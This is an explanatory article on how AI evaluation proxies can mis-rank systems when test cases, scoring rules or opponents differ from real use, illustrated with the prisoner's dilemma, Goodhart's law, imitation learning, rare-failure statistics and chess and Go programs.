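# How evaluations can reward behaviour that fails under realistic conditions

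## What an evaluation proxy is and how it can favour the wrong behaviour

An evaluation proxy is a test score that stands in for how well a system will do in real use. Developers and buyers of AI systems rely on such scores because observing a system in real use is slow, expensive or dangerous. A self-driving car tested in city traffic can kill someone. A program that predicts which patients will fall ill may take years to prove right or wrong, and a company that tries out a new chatbot on a million customers can lose money when it answers badly. A test in a simulator, on old records or on invented questions can produce a score within a day.

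Medicine has long used such stand-ins. A drug trial may measure blood pressure instead of strokes, because strokes are rare and take years to occur. Statisticians call this kind of measure a surrogate endpoint, and they accept it as support for a claim about the final outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population the claim is about. Kaur (2026) applies the same condition to AI testing in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

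Whether a test score meets that condition depends largely on the cases behind it. The test distribution is the set of cases, opponents, partners or prompts that a test draws on, and how often each occurs. The deployment distribution is the set of cases that a system encounters in real use, and how often each occurs. An average score weights a system's results on each kind of case by how often that kind comes up, so the same system usually has different averages under the two distributions.

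The two averages can differ without misleading someone who only wants to pick the best system. If every candidate loses ten points between test and use, the top scorer is still the right choice. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) describes a planning contest among 20 teams that comes close to this. Scores averaged 11.3 points lower on the private cases than on the public ones, but the two rankings correlated. The harm comes from rank reversal, where one system beats another on the test but loses to it in real use. A buyer who goes by the score then buys the worse system, and a developer who keeps adjusting a system to raise its score may be training it to do the wrong thing.

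In programming, for example, *RealSWE* (2026) compared seven language models on coding tasks, using both the original problem statements and sparser requests like those users write. All seven solved fewer tasks from the realistic requests, and their ranking changed. Four models near the top had scored within 1.7 percentage points of one another on the original statements, but their scores spread over 3.3 points on the realistic requests. These gaps are small enough that chance could have changed the order. The realistic requests are also still a test, so the study compares two proxies, one of which is closer to actual use.

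### Three faults in the choice of cases

A test distribution can go wrong in three ways, and it helps to keep them apart because each calls for a different repair.

Many randomly generated test cases seldom occur in real use. Suppose a company compares two spelling checkers on text in which a program has replaced letters at random. Nearly every replacement produces a non-word, which the first checker catches by looking words up in a dictionary. But people write "form" for "from" and "there" for "their", and a dictionary lookup misses these errors because all four are real words. The second checker uses the rest of the sentence to determine which word belongs. It may score lower on the random text because it sometimes flags correct words, and still be the only one of the two that helps a writer much.

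An unrepresentative test uses real cases in the wrong proportions. In an invented example, a courier firm has to choose between two vans. Van A delivers 20 parcels an hour on country rounds and 10 in town, while van B delivers 14 on either. The firm tries both for a week in which 80% of the hours happen to be country rounds, and van A wins by 18 parcels an hour to 14. If 90% of the firm's usual hours are in town, van A will average only 11 parcels an hour, and van B will still average 14. The firm measured each van correctly on each kind of round, but its test gave country rounds too much weight. If van A had also been faster in town, it would have won whatever the weights.

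*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Here the kinds of case are levels of difficulty. The comparison between two models depends on the gap between them at each level and on how many of the benchmark's tasks are at that level. The paper measures the mismatch between a benchmark and its intended use by what share of the tasks would have to change in difficulty, and by how much, for the benchmark to have the same distribution of difficulty as the intended use. It proves that this quantity controls how much the benchmark can distort the difference between two models.

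When testers use whatever cases are easiest to get, they are likely to include them in the wrong proportions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on such convenience sampling. We can't infer from this figure how many of those benchmarks rank systems wrongly.

A narrow test leaves out whole kinds of case. A learner driver who practises only in an empty car park meets no cyclists or junctions, and giving some of those hours more weight cannot add them. The car park also has no other drivers who react to the learner. On a road, a learner who brakes late forces the car behind to brake too, which changes the situation the learner faces a moment later. Open-loop evaluation leaves out this effect even when it includes plenty of real traffic, because it scores a system's outputs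 against a recording that those outputs cannot change. Some narrowness is unavoidable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that AI systems have so many possible uses that no set of pre-release tests can anticipate every way they might fail.

Adding more cases of the same kind will not fix any of these faults. Kaur treats the size of a sample and its resemblance to real use as separate conditions. Kaur calculates that a tester who wants at most a 5% chance of passing a chatbot that gives harmful answers to one prompt in a hundred must test 299 prompts and see no harmful answers. This calculation applies to prompts like those in the test. If users send other kinds of prompts, a larger test will estimate the rate of harmful answers to the test's kind of prompt more precisely, without showing how often users will receive them.

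### Right cases, wrong marks

A faulty scoring rule is a different problem. A test can use exactly the cases that occur in real use, in the right proportions, and still score them wrongly. For example, a driving examiner might take candidates through ordinary traffic but give the highest mark to whoever finishes the route first.

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collected 28 cases in which AI systems scored well but disappointed in use, and they attributed many of these to wrong measures. In one case, a health-care program used patients' cost to an insurer to measure how much care they needed. Adding more patients, or a better mix of patients, would not have fixed this, because the program would have scored the new ones by cost too. Mondal and Bhardwaj also list this program among systems whose good averages hid bad results for one group, because it enrolled Black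 patients too seldom. Faults of scoring and faults of selection can therefore occur together. Because the two researchers chose the 28 cases for their disappointing outcomes, the cases cannot show how often either fault arises.

### A worked example: the iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, a simple game, the choice of opponent alone can reverse the ranking of strategies, even though the scoring rule is sound. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, defecting always scores higher, by 5 points to 3 against a cooperator and by 1 to 0 against a defector. In the iterated version, the same two players play many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier choices.

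This example uses two strategies for a game of 200 rounds. "Always defect" defects in every round. "Tit for tat" cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. All the averages in the next three paragraphs are calculated from the payoffs.

Suppose first that the test opponent tosses a coin before every move. "Always defect" gets 5 points in half the rounds and 1 in the other half, an average of 3. No strategy can do better against this opponent. "Tit for tat" copies the opponent's previous move, which is independent of the current one, so the four combinations of moves come up equally often and it averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25. A tester who used only this opponent would recommend "always defect".

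Suppose the partners play "tit for tat" instead. "Always defect" gets 5 points in the first round, but its partner defects from then on, so it gets only 1 point in each of the remaining 199 rounds. Its total is 204 points, or 1.02 a round. Two "tit for tat" players cooperate throughout and get 3 points each per round.

| Partner | "Always defect", points a round | "Tit for tat", points a round |
|---|---|---|
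| Moves at random | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Plays "tit for tat" | 1.02 | 3.00 |
| Plays "always defect" | 1.00 | 0.995 |

Unlike the other opponents, the random opponent doesn't respond to what a player does. The test therefore leaves out retaliation, which is what lowers a defector's score in a long game, so it is flawed by its narrowness as well as its randomness. How much this matters depends on the mix of partners in real use and the length of the game. If some partners move at random and the rest play "tit for tat", "always defect" remains the better strategy as long as random players make up more than about 72% of the total. Against a partner who plays "tit for tat", "always defect" comes out ahead in a game of one round, ties in a game of two and falls behind from the third round on.

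### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this game famous with two computer tournaments, the second of which he described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). He invited experts to submit programs for the first. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program called RANDOM, which cooperated or defected with equal probability. "Tit for tat" won. The 62 entrants in the second tournament knew the results of the first. RANDOM took part again, and "tit for tat" won again.

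The first tournament included RANDOM, so its scores show how the programs would have ranked if RANDOM had been the only opponent. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) prints the full table. Against RANDOM, "tit for tat" scored 441 points in 200 rounds, the lowest of all fifteen programs and below even the 450 that RANDOM scored against a copy of itself. An entry known as Downing scored highest, with 604. Over the whole tournament, however, "tit for tat" came first with an average of 504 points a game, while Downing came tenth with 391.

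Friedman's entry shows what causes such a reversal. It cooperates until the other side defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game. RANDOM soon defects, so against it Friedman's entry played almost like a program that always defects, and scored 598 points, close to the 600 expected for that strategy. Against Downing, which also defected now and then, the same rule earned it 207 points, while "tit for tat" earned 597. It finished seventh, with an average of 473.

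The table also separates the choice of cases from the scoring rule, because the scoring rule can change while the games stay the same. Axelrod ranked programs by total points. Rapoport and colleagues instead counted how many opponents each program had outscored, and "tit for tat" dropped from first place to last, since a program that only copies its partner can never finish ahead of it. The two rankings were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.10, where 1 would mean the same order). Whichever opponents are chosen, counting wins suits someone who wants to beat rivals but not someone who wants points.

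Axelrod meant his tournaments as a guide to everyday dealings between people, so they were an evaluation proxy, and later researchers have examined how far their result generalises. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, revived the original programs and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. "Tit for tat" won 63% of the repetitions. It still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments when the researchers added one to four newer strategies, so the result is robust within a field like Axelrod's.

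"Tit for tat" does much less well under other conditions. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of turning into its opposite, it fell out of the top ten. After a single slip, two players of "tit for tat" retaliate in turn, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another slip occurs. In a field of 272 strategies without such slips, the best of the original programs came sixteenth, and it was not "tit for tat". Researchers had trained most of the top programs by machine. The original field had been unusually friendly, with cooperation in 75% of moves, partly because many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed their programs to cooperate with "tit for tat". A test that corrects for a random opponent can therefore have a bias of its own.

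Several kinds of evidence about such biases exist, and they can establish different things. Mathematical theory can establish the conditions under which a ranking must survive a change of cases, but not whether a given test meets them. Experiments with games can be exact, because the rules are known and a researcher can compute how much a strategy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it (its exploitability), but a result about poker need not hold for medicine. Researchers can re-test a system on later data, in another hospital or in a simulator that responds to its actions, and see how the change affects its score, though the harder test is still a proxy. Experts and users who judge a system's answers can catch a faulty scoring rule, but they have errors and preferences of their own. Forecasts made before a system's release and checked afterwards come closest to the real question. They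 provide evidence about what *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) classes as criterion validity, the agreement of a score with an outside standard, and in particular about predictive validity, which is how well a test score forecasts performance in real use.

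## What theory says about when a test score carries over to real use

An average score is a sum with one term for each kind of case. Suppose kind i makes up a share p(i) of the test, and a system scores s(i) on it. Then

test score = p(1) × s(1) + p(2) × s(2) + …

In real use, the shares are q(i), and the system's score is the same sum with q in place of p. The test score minus the real-use score is the sum of (p(i) − q(i)) × s(i) over all kinds.

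If every s(i) lies between 0 and 1, this gap can be no larger than the test's total excess, which is the sum of p(i) − q(i) over the kinds of case that are more common in the test than in use. The test overstates a system by this full amount when the system scores 1 on all of those kinds and 0 on all the others. Because both sets of shares add up to 1, the shortfall on the remaining kinds is just as large, so the same limit holds when the test understates a system.

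Statisticians call this quantity the total variation distance between the two distributions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes it informally as the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no case in common. If the distance between a test and real use is 0.05, the test can misstate a system's score by at most 0.05. One system's lead over another can change by up to 0.10, because one score may fall while the other rises. A system that leads by more than 0.10 on this test must therefore also lead in use.

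The argument assumes that a system scores the same on a given kind of case in the test and in use. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) drops this assumption and proves a similar bound for programs that sort cases into two classes, such as spam filters. The bound is looser because it uses a measure twice as large as the total variation distance. It also has an extra term for changes in the right answers. Two people may receive the same newsletter and only one of them may regard it as spam, so a filter can be right for one and wrong for the other. *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides by Tian (2024), calls a change in the cases "covariate shift" and a change in the right answers "posterior drift".

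An evaluator who does not know the deployment distribution cannot compute its distance from the test distribution. Even a sample of real cases may not be enough, since Ben-David and colleagues point out that this distance cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They also consider it too strict, because it allows for errors on the worst possible set of cases, whereas programs of a given type can make only certain patterns of error.

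They therefore proposed a narrower measure, which counts only the sets of cases on which two programs of the same type could disagree. In outline, the evaluator pools cases from the test and from real use and trains a program to tell which source each came from. If the best such program does little better than chance, the two collections are close. This requires cases from real use but not the right answers for them. The resulting bound also includes the lowest combined error that any one program of the type being evaluated can achieve across the two settings, which cannot be determined from unlabelled cases. If no program of that type can do well in both settings, a good test score is weak evidence of good performance in real use.

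All these limits describe the worst case, and accuracy on new data often follows accuracy on old data much more closely than they require.

### A rank reversal and its repair

A ranking of two systems can reverse within these limits. For example, a hypothetical system A could be slightly better than system B on routine cases and much worse on hard ones.

| System | Routine cases | Hard cases | Average with 5% hard cases | Average with 30% hard cases |
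|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.941 | 0.746 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.924 | 0.891 |

A wins on a test where 5% of the cases are hard, but B wins by a much larger margin in real use if 30% are hard. The distance between the two distributions is 0.25, since routine cases make up 95% of the test and 70% of real use. A's score falls by 0.195 and B's by about 0.03, both within the limit set by that distance. An evaluator relying on the distance alone could have been sure of the ranking in real use only if A had led by more than 0.50 on the test, and its lead was less than 0.02.

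Weighting each test case by how common its kind is in use, relative to the test, corrects the scores. Hard cases are six times as common in use as in the test (0.30 / 0.05), so each one counts six times. Each routine case counts 0.74 times (0.70 / 0.95). Reweighting the existing test results gives 0.746 for A and 0.891 for B, which match their scores in use.

Reweighting requires the evaluator to know how common each kind of case is in real use. An evaluator who doesn't know this can still publish a separate score for each kind and work out the share of hard cases at which the ranking changes. A and B tie when one case in 13 (about 7.7%) is hard. A buyer then needs only to judge whether hard cases are more or less common than that, which is easier than estimating their exact share.

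Reweighting works only if the right answers are the same in the test and in use. Mohri makes the same assumption for correcting a biased sample in *Advanced Machine Learning*, a set of course slides. Reweighting also requires that every kind of case that occurs in use occur in the test. If the test omits a kind, the weight for that kind would be its share in use divided by zero, and there would be no results to weight.

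The harm from an omission depends on what share of real cases the test leaves out. Suppose a tenth of real cases are of a third kind that the test lacks, and 30% of the rest are hard. B leads by 0.145 on the cases the test covers, which adds 0.13 to its overall lead. Even if A handled every omitted case perfectly and B failed them all, A would gain only 0.10, so B must still win. If the omitted kind makes up a fifth of real cases, B's lead from the rest shrinks to 0.116 and A could gain up to 0.20. The evaluator can then no longer tell from the test which system is better, whatever weights they use.

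Reweighting also makes the score depend more on luck. In a test of 1,000 cases with 50 hard ones, each hard case carries 0.6% of the reweighted score. With only two hard ones, each would carry 15%, and one lucky answer could decide the ranking. The kinds of case also have to be narrow enough. If the hard cases in use are harder than those in the test, reweighting will correct the proportions, but the score on hard cases will still be too high.

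Developers who have many convenient cases and a few real ones to train on must also decide how much weight to give each collection. Ben-David and colleagues analysed this choice. In telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, a well-chosen weighting of both collections did better than using either alone or counting every case equally. The best weighting depends on the size of both collections and how much they differ, so a few real cases should count for more when the convenient ones are a poor match.

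### Choosing the top scorer

Choosing the best of many systems by a proxy adds a further error, even if the proxy is about right for the average system. The test in the example overstated A by 0.195 and B by only about 0.03, which put A first. In general, a system reaches the top of a ranking partly by being good and partly by suiting the test. The more systems a buyer compares, the more likely one of them suits the test unusually well.

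Developers who adjust a system to raise its score strengthen this effect. When 5% of the test cases are hard, a gain of one percentage point on routine cases raises the score as much as a gain of 19 points on hard ones. In use, where 30% of cases are hard, it matches a gain of only 2.3 points on hard ones. A change that gains one point on routine cases and loses ten on hard ones therefore raises the test score by 0.45 points but lowers the score in use by 2.3 points. A developer who keeps every change that improves the test score will keep this one, and many such changes can turn a system like B into a system like A.

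This is an instance of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The regressional and extremal forms require only selection by a proxy. The causal form arises when someone's intervention changes the link between the proxy and the goal, as when a teacher alters the marks. The adversarial form arises when another party with different aims exploits the proxy.

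In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus random error. Suppose 100 systems have true success rates that average 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the test's errors have the same standard deviation. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the top scorer will average about 88% on the test but only about 79% in use. Picking the top scorer is still sensible, because a system picked at random would average 70%, and even the system with the highest true success rate would average only about 83%.

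*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this form with a basketball team that chooses its players by height alone, and calls it the easiest to deal with. Someone who knows how large the errors usually are can lower every estimate accordingly. The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether this form belongs under Goodhart's law, since any imperfect measure leaves some error and the law is supposed to be about things going unexpectedly wrong. The objection is stronger for a buyer who only needs a ranking, because under the assumptions above the top scorer is still the best bet. It is weaker when the errors differ systematically between systems, as they did between A and B. Retesting the winner on fresh cases of the same mix would expose a score that came from a lucky draw, but A would win again because the fresh cases would have the same surplus of routine ones.

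The extremal form is more dangerous. A proxy may track the goal well across ordinary systems but stop doing so at the extremes, where selection leads. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Readings below that speed may predict wind damage well, but the relation will differ at the top of the scale. They also describe formulas fitted to a limited range of data. A straight line can fit a gentle curve closely within that range and miss badly outside it. An evaluator who has seen only ordinary systems has no data showing where the proxy stops tracking the goal.

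Whether selecting for high scores does harm or just yields less than the scores suggest also depends on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed a model in which the proxy is the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, they found only a very weak Goodhart effect. Under a power law, huge errors are still rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. If the errors follow a power law and are more prone to extremes than the goal itself, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers, so a higher score there tends to indicate a worse system.

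This result does not apply directly to a success rate, because its error cannot exceed 1. It fits open-ended measures better, such as points in a game or minutes users spend on a site. An evaluator also needs some results from real use to learn how the errors are distributed, since test scores show only the sum of quality and error.

### Mistakes that lead to further mistakes

In a task with many steps, a system's actions partly determine which cases it meets next, as they did for the learner driver who braked late.

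Imitation learning trains a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each situation, to copy an expert. The obvious way to test such a policy, called open-loop evaluation, is to compare its choices with the expert's in situations recorded while the expert was in control. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a policy with a low error rate on this test can still incur losses that grow with the square of the task's length when it controls the task itself.

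The result applies to a policy that departs from the expert with probability e, on average, in the situations the expert meets. If the task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, the policy's expected total cost can exceed the expert's by up to e × T². With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 10. If each mistake added cost only on the step where it happened, and the error rate stayed the same, the expected extra cost would be at most e × T, or 0.1.

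The square arises because the first mistake can come at any of T steps and can affect up to T steps. Until then, the policy is in situations the expert would meet, where its error rate is known. After the first mistake, it may enter situations that the recording does not contain, and in the worst case it then incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) expresses this as a sum over all steps of the chance that the first mistake happens at that step, multiplied by the number of steps remaining. For the numbers above, the sum is about 4.9, roughly half the limit, because a first mistake happens about halfway through on average. For a task of 1,000 steps, it is about 368, compared with 1 if mistakes did not compound.

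Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite examples in which the cost grows with the square of T, so nobody can improve the limit without further assumptions. They also prove a milder limit, u × T × e, where e is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small and the cost grows only in proportion to T.

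The ability to recover from mistakes can therefore determine which of two policies is better. Suppose policy C makes mistakes in 0.1% of the recorded situations and never recovers from one. Policy D makes mistakes in 0.2% of situations, both recorded ones and those it creates itself, and loses one step each time. C scores better on the recorded situations, but over 100 steps in use, C loses about 4.9 steps on average and D loses 0.2.

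Reweighting cannot fix this test, because the recording lacks the situations that follow C's mistakes. There is also no single deployment distribution to match, because C and D reach different situations. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) treats the situations the expert reaches as the training distribution and those the learner reaches as the test distribution.

DAgger, the method Ross and colleagues devised, collects the missing situations. The policy acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the policy reaches, and the next policy is trained on all the data gathered so far. DAgger did better than earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros. The corresponding step for an evaluator is closed-loop evaluation, which lets the policy act and scores what follows.

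Later work has narrowed the claim that copying from recordings must go wrong in long tasks. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied policies trained only on recordings with a logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. They proved that such a policy does not necessarily need more demonstrations as the task gets longer. The proof assumes that total reward stays within a fixed range, that the learner chooses from a set of policies that includes the expert's, and that this set does not become more complex with task length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the policy did not fall further behind the expert as the task got longer.

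These results concern how much data a learner needs. They do not give an evaluator a better way to estimate how badly a system will perform in use from its error rate on recordings. Foster and colleagues confirm that the old way of converting one to the other is the best possible in general. They add that its assumptions are often too coarse to explain when real systems become unstable.

Counting mistakes means little for continuous actions such as steering angles, because a copied angle is almost never exactly right. Small deviations can also grow. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs a problem in which the expected difference between two paths grows by at least a constant factor at every step, up to a fixed limit. A difference that grew by 5% a step would be about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

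An evaluator who has only recordings does not know how well the policy recovers from errors, so they cannot tell whether an error rate of 0.001 will lead to a loss of a tenth of a step or several steps.

### Failures too rare for the test to show

Some failures are serious enough to matter even if they occur once in 100,000 cases, but a test can easily miss failures that rare. If a system fails with probability f in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when f × n is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time.

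Kaur's figure of 299 prompts for a failure rate of one in a hundred comes from the same calculation. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the evaluator needs about 474,000 trials in total to support the same claim. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more general formula for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence with no failures, the bound is about 4.6/n.

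Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not appear in a clinical trial. The rule gives an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that when companies use the bound to classify how common a side effect is, some effects never observed in trials can appear more common than they are. The rule also applies within subgroups, with n as the subgroup's size. If 1% of 300,000 clean trials are in Welsh, the bound for Welsh speakers is based on 3,000 trials and is 1 in 1,000.

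The strength of a clean result also depends on how well the testers looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero side effects to ask how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. If a grader notices only half of a chatbot's harmful answers, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The bound also assumes that trials are independent. A tester who writes 300 prompts and has a program reword each one 1,000 times nominally has 300,000 trials. If all the rewordings of a prompt succeed or fail together, the test has only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100.

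Short tests cannot reliably rank systems by their rare failures. A system that fails once in 20,000 cases has a 61% chance of completing 10,000 trials without failing, and one that fails once in two million will almost certainly do so too. Most of the time the two will look equally safe, and whichever does slightly better on common cases will rank higher, even if its rare failures are a hundred times as frequent.

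The rule of three also assumes that the trials come from real use. Deployment simulation is meant to meet this condition by testing a new model on real users' conversations. For other tests, the gap bound implies that if a test is at a distance of 0.01 from real use, the failure rate in use may be as much as 0.01 higher than in the test. Then 300,000 trials without a failure establish only that the rate in use is below about 1 in 100, and three million would hardly improve on that.

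An evaluator can put a useful upper limit on the failure rate in use if no kind of case is much more common in use than in the test. In the earlier example, hard cases were six times as common in use as in the test, and routine ones were less common, so the failure rate in use is at most six times the rate in the test. This means 1.8 million test trials without a failure would be enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 in use. But the evaluator must already know the factor of six, and can't learn it by running more test trials.

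## Game programs tested against random, familiar and hostile opponents

A game program's test opponents largely determine which positions it has to handle. The easiest opponent to build picks legal moves at random. In competitions, the program faces stronger opponents, usually programs that other teams have built in much the same way. Researchers can also train an opponent solely to beat one program.

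In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, testing two strategies against a random opponent ranked them in the wrong order. This kind of test has done less harm in chess. In poker and Go, however, some of the strongest programs had serious weaknesses that games against other strong programs did not reveal.

### Chess against a random mover

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 language models at chess against a program that picks legal moves at random. Each model played 30 games as Black. On its turn, it could request the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it failed to give a valid command three times in a row or used up ten exchanges without moving. A game that reached 100 moves was a draw.

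Most of the language models could not consistently beat a chess opponent that moved at random, even though such an opponent leaves its pieces undefended and ignores threats to its king. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering, won 45.4% of their games on average. Non-reasoning models won 0.7%, and 71.9% of their games ended because the model broke the rules for interacting with the game. Qwen2.5-Max, one of the best non-reasoning models, gave valid commands throughout but drew 29 of its 30 games because they reached 100 moves without a checkmate.

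OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, won 27 games and drew three. Kolasani and colleagues then matched it against Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable levels that have approximate chess.com ratings. Counting a draw as half a win, o3 scored 72% against the level rated 750 and 3% against the level rated 1,375. Its results gave it an estimated rating of 758. The average chess.com player is rated 611, and the site's top player, Magnus Carlsen, is rated 2,839.

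These are Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. A player with rating R who meets one with rating S should score, on average, this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

The random mover has a rating of −122 on this scale. A player rated 758 should score 99.4% against it, and a player rated 1,758 should score 99.998%. Over 30 games, the weaker player would drop about 0.2 points and the stronger one almost none. Games against a random mover therefore can't distinguish an ordinary online player from one who would beat that player nearly every time.

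Kolasani and colleagues use the random stage as an inexpensive check on whether a model can follow instructions and finish a game, and play only promising models against the engine. Their other experiments support treating the score this way. A small reasoning model, o4-mini, scored 73% against the random mover under the standard rules and 97% when the prompt already contained the board and the legal moves, and it only had to name a move. DeepSeek-R1 scored 32% alone and 63% in a team where another model read several suggestions and issued the command. In both cases, the opponent was the same and the score changed mainly because the model had less trouble with the commands.

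The random stage also ranked the better models well. Seven of them have scores against both the random mover and Dragon's lowest level, and the two rankings correlate at 0.93, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped. Chance could easily account for both swaps, since each model played only 27 to 40 games against the engine. However, the scores against the random mover understated the gaps between models. o3 led Grok 3 Mini at its high setting by 10 points against the random mover (96% to 86%, over at least 40 games each) and by 47 points against Dragon's fifth level (72% to 25%).

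By November 2026, the best models had ratings above this range. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an independent online ranking, rates models from their games against each other and against engines with fixed ratings. It rated Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, at 2,243, though from only 13 games and with a 95% interval of 2,038 to 2,449. It rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its high setting, at 1,996 from 61 games. Lichess and chess.com use different rating scales, so these figures are not directly comparable with o3's 758.

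Games against the random mover still separate weak models from one another. The random mover won 1,458 of its 2,003 games in this ranking, and 70 of the 136 model versions rate below it. Illegal moves probably explain much of this. A model that makes two illegal attempts in one turn forfeits the game. If each attempt has an 80% chance of being legal, the model has a 4% chance of forfeiting each turn and gets through 40 turns in about one game in five.

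*ChessArena* (2026) found that some language models lose to an opponent that moves at random, and that none of the 13 it tested could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur. Newer models have done better against Maia-1100, and twenty model versions now rate above it in the online ranking, although several have played very few games.

Testing single moves also avoids the choice of opponent. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) gives models 100 positions, each with one best move. The positions come from games in which each side made six random moves before an engine of varying strength took over. Epoch AI kept positions where the engine had missed the only best move. Five people each tried 20 of the puzzles. Players rated 2,400 and 2,035 both solved 75%, while one rated 2,265 solved 50%. With so few puzzles each, chance could explain why the scores did not follow the ratings.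 The puzzles also don't test whether a model can turn a long series of acceptable moves into a win, which Qwen2.5-Max failed to do.

### Random playouts in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and it is hard to write a formula for who is ahead in an unfinished game. Many Go programs of the 2000s instead judged a position by finishing the game many times with random moves for both sides, each completion being called a playout. The share of playouts a player wins is a proxy for how good the position would be for that player if both sides played well.

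Random playouts fail as a proxy when one particular reply matters. Suppose Black makes a threat and only one of White's 20 possible replies refutes it. A White player choosing at random misses that reply 19 times out of 20, so the threat succeeds in 95% of playouts, though it never succeeds against a competent player. A program that relied on playouts alone would choose this threat over a solid move that wins 70% of the time.

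Searching deeper reduces the error, because the program then keeps a separate record for each reply. Suppose it tries each of White's 20 replies ten times. Black fails all ten times after one of them, so the program selects that reply for White in the next 800 playouts. Black has now succeeded in 190 of 1,000 playouts, or 19%, and this rate keeps falling as the program runs more.

A defence that takes several exact moves requires an even deeper search. If White must find three such moves, each among 20 possibilities, random play finds all three once in 8,000 tries on average. A program that keeps records only for White's first reply still chooses the other two moves at random. The right first reply then succeeds only once in every 400 times it is tried, which is hardly enough to make it stand out.

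Programmers can also improve the moves in the playouts, but a policy that plays better does not always evaluate positions better. In *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, Gelly and Silver (2007) tried a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. On a 9-by-9 board, their Go program did better with this policy than with random playouts, but worse than with a set of handwritten rules, even though the rules were weaker than the trained policy as a player.

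In *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, Silver and Tesauro (2009) argued that playouts need balance more than strength. If the two sides' mistakes cancel out, the average result stays close to the result of good play. A policy that attacks well and defends badly might win many games, but its playouts would favour whichever side is attacking. Silver and Tesauro trained policies for balance on very small boards and halved the mean squared error of random playouts. These policies also performed better in a simple search than policies trained for strength.

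### Close matches between exploitable poker programs

Many contests avoid random players by having strong programs play one another. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes one for language models in which every pair plays more than a hundred matches. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes its extension to poker and to Werewolf, a game of detecting liars. Playing many matches reduces the effect of luck but doesn't add new kinds of opponent, so a weakness that no entrant exploits will stay hidden however long the contest lasts.

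A strategy's exploitability does not depend on which opponents enter a tournament. The best response to a fixed strategy is the strategy that wins the most against it. Exploitability is how much less the fixed strategy wins against its best response than perfect play guarantees. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss and neither side has an advantage, perfect play guarantees at least breaking even on average, so exploitability is the average amount the best response wins.

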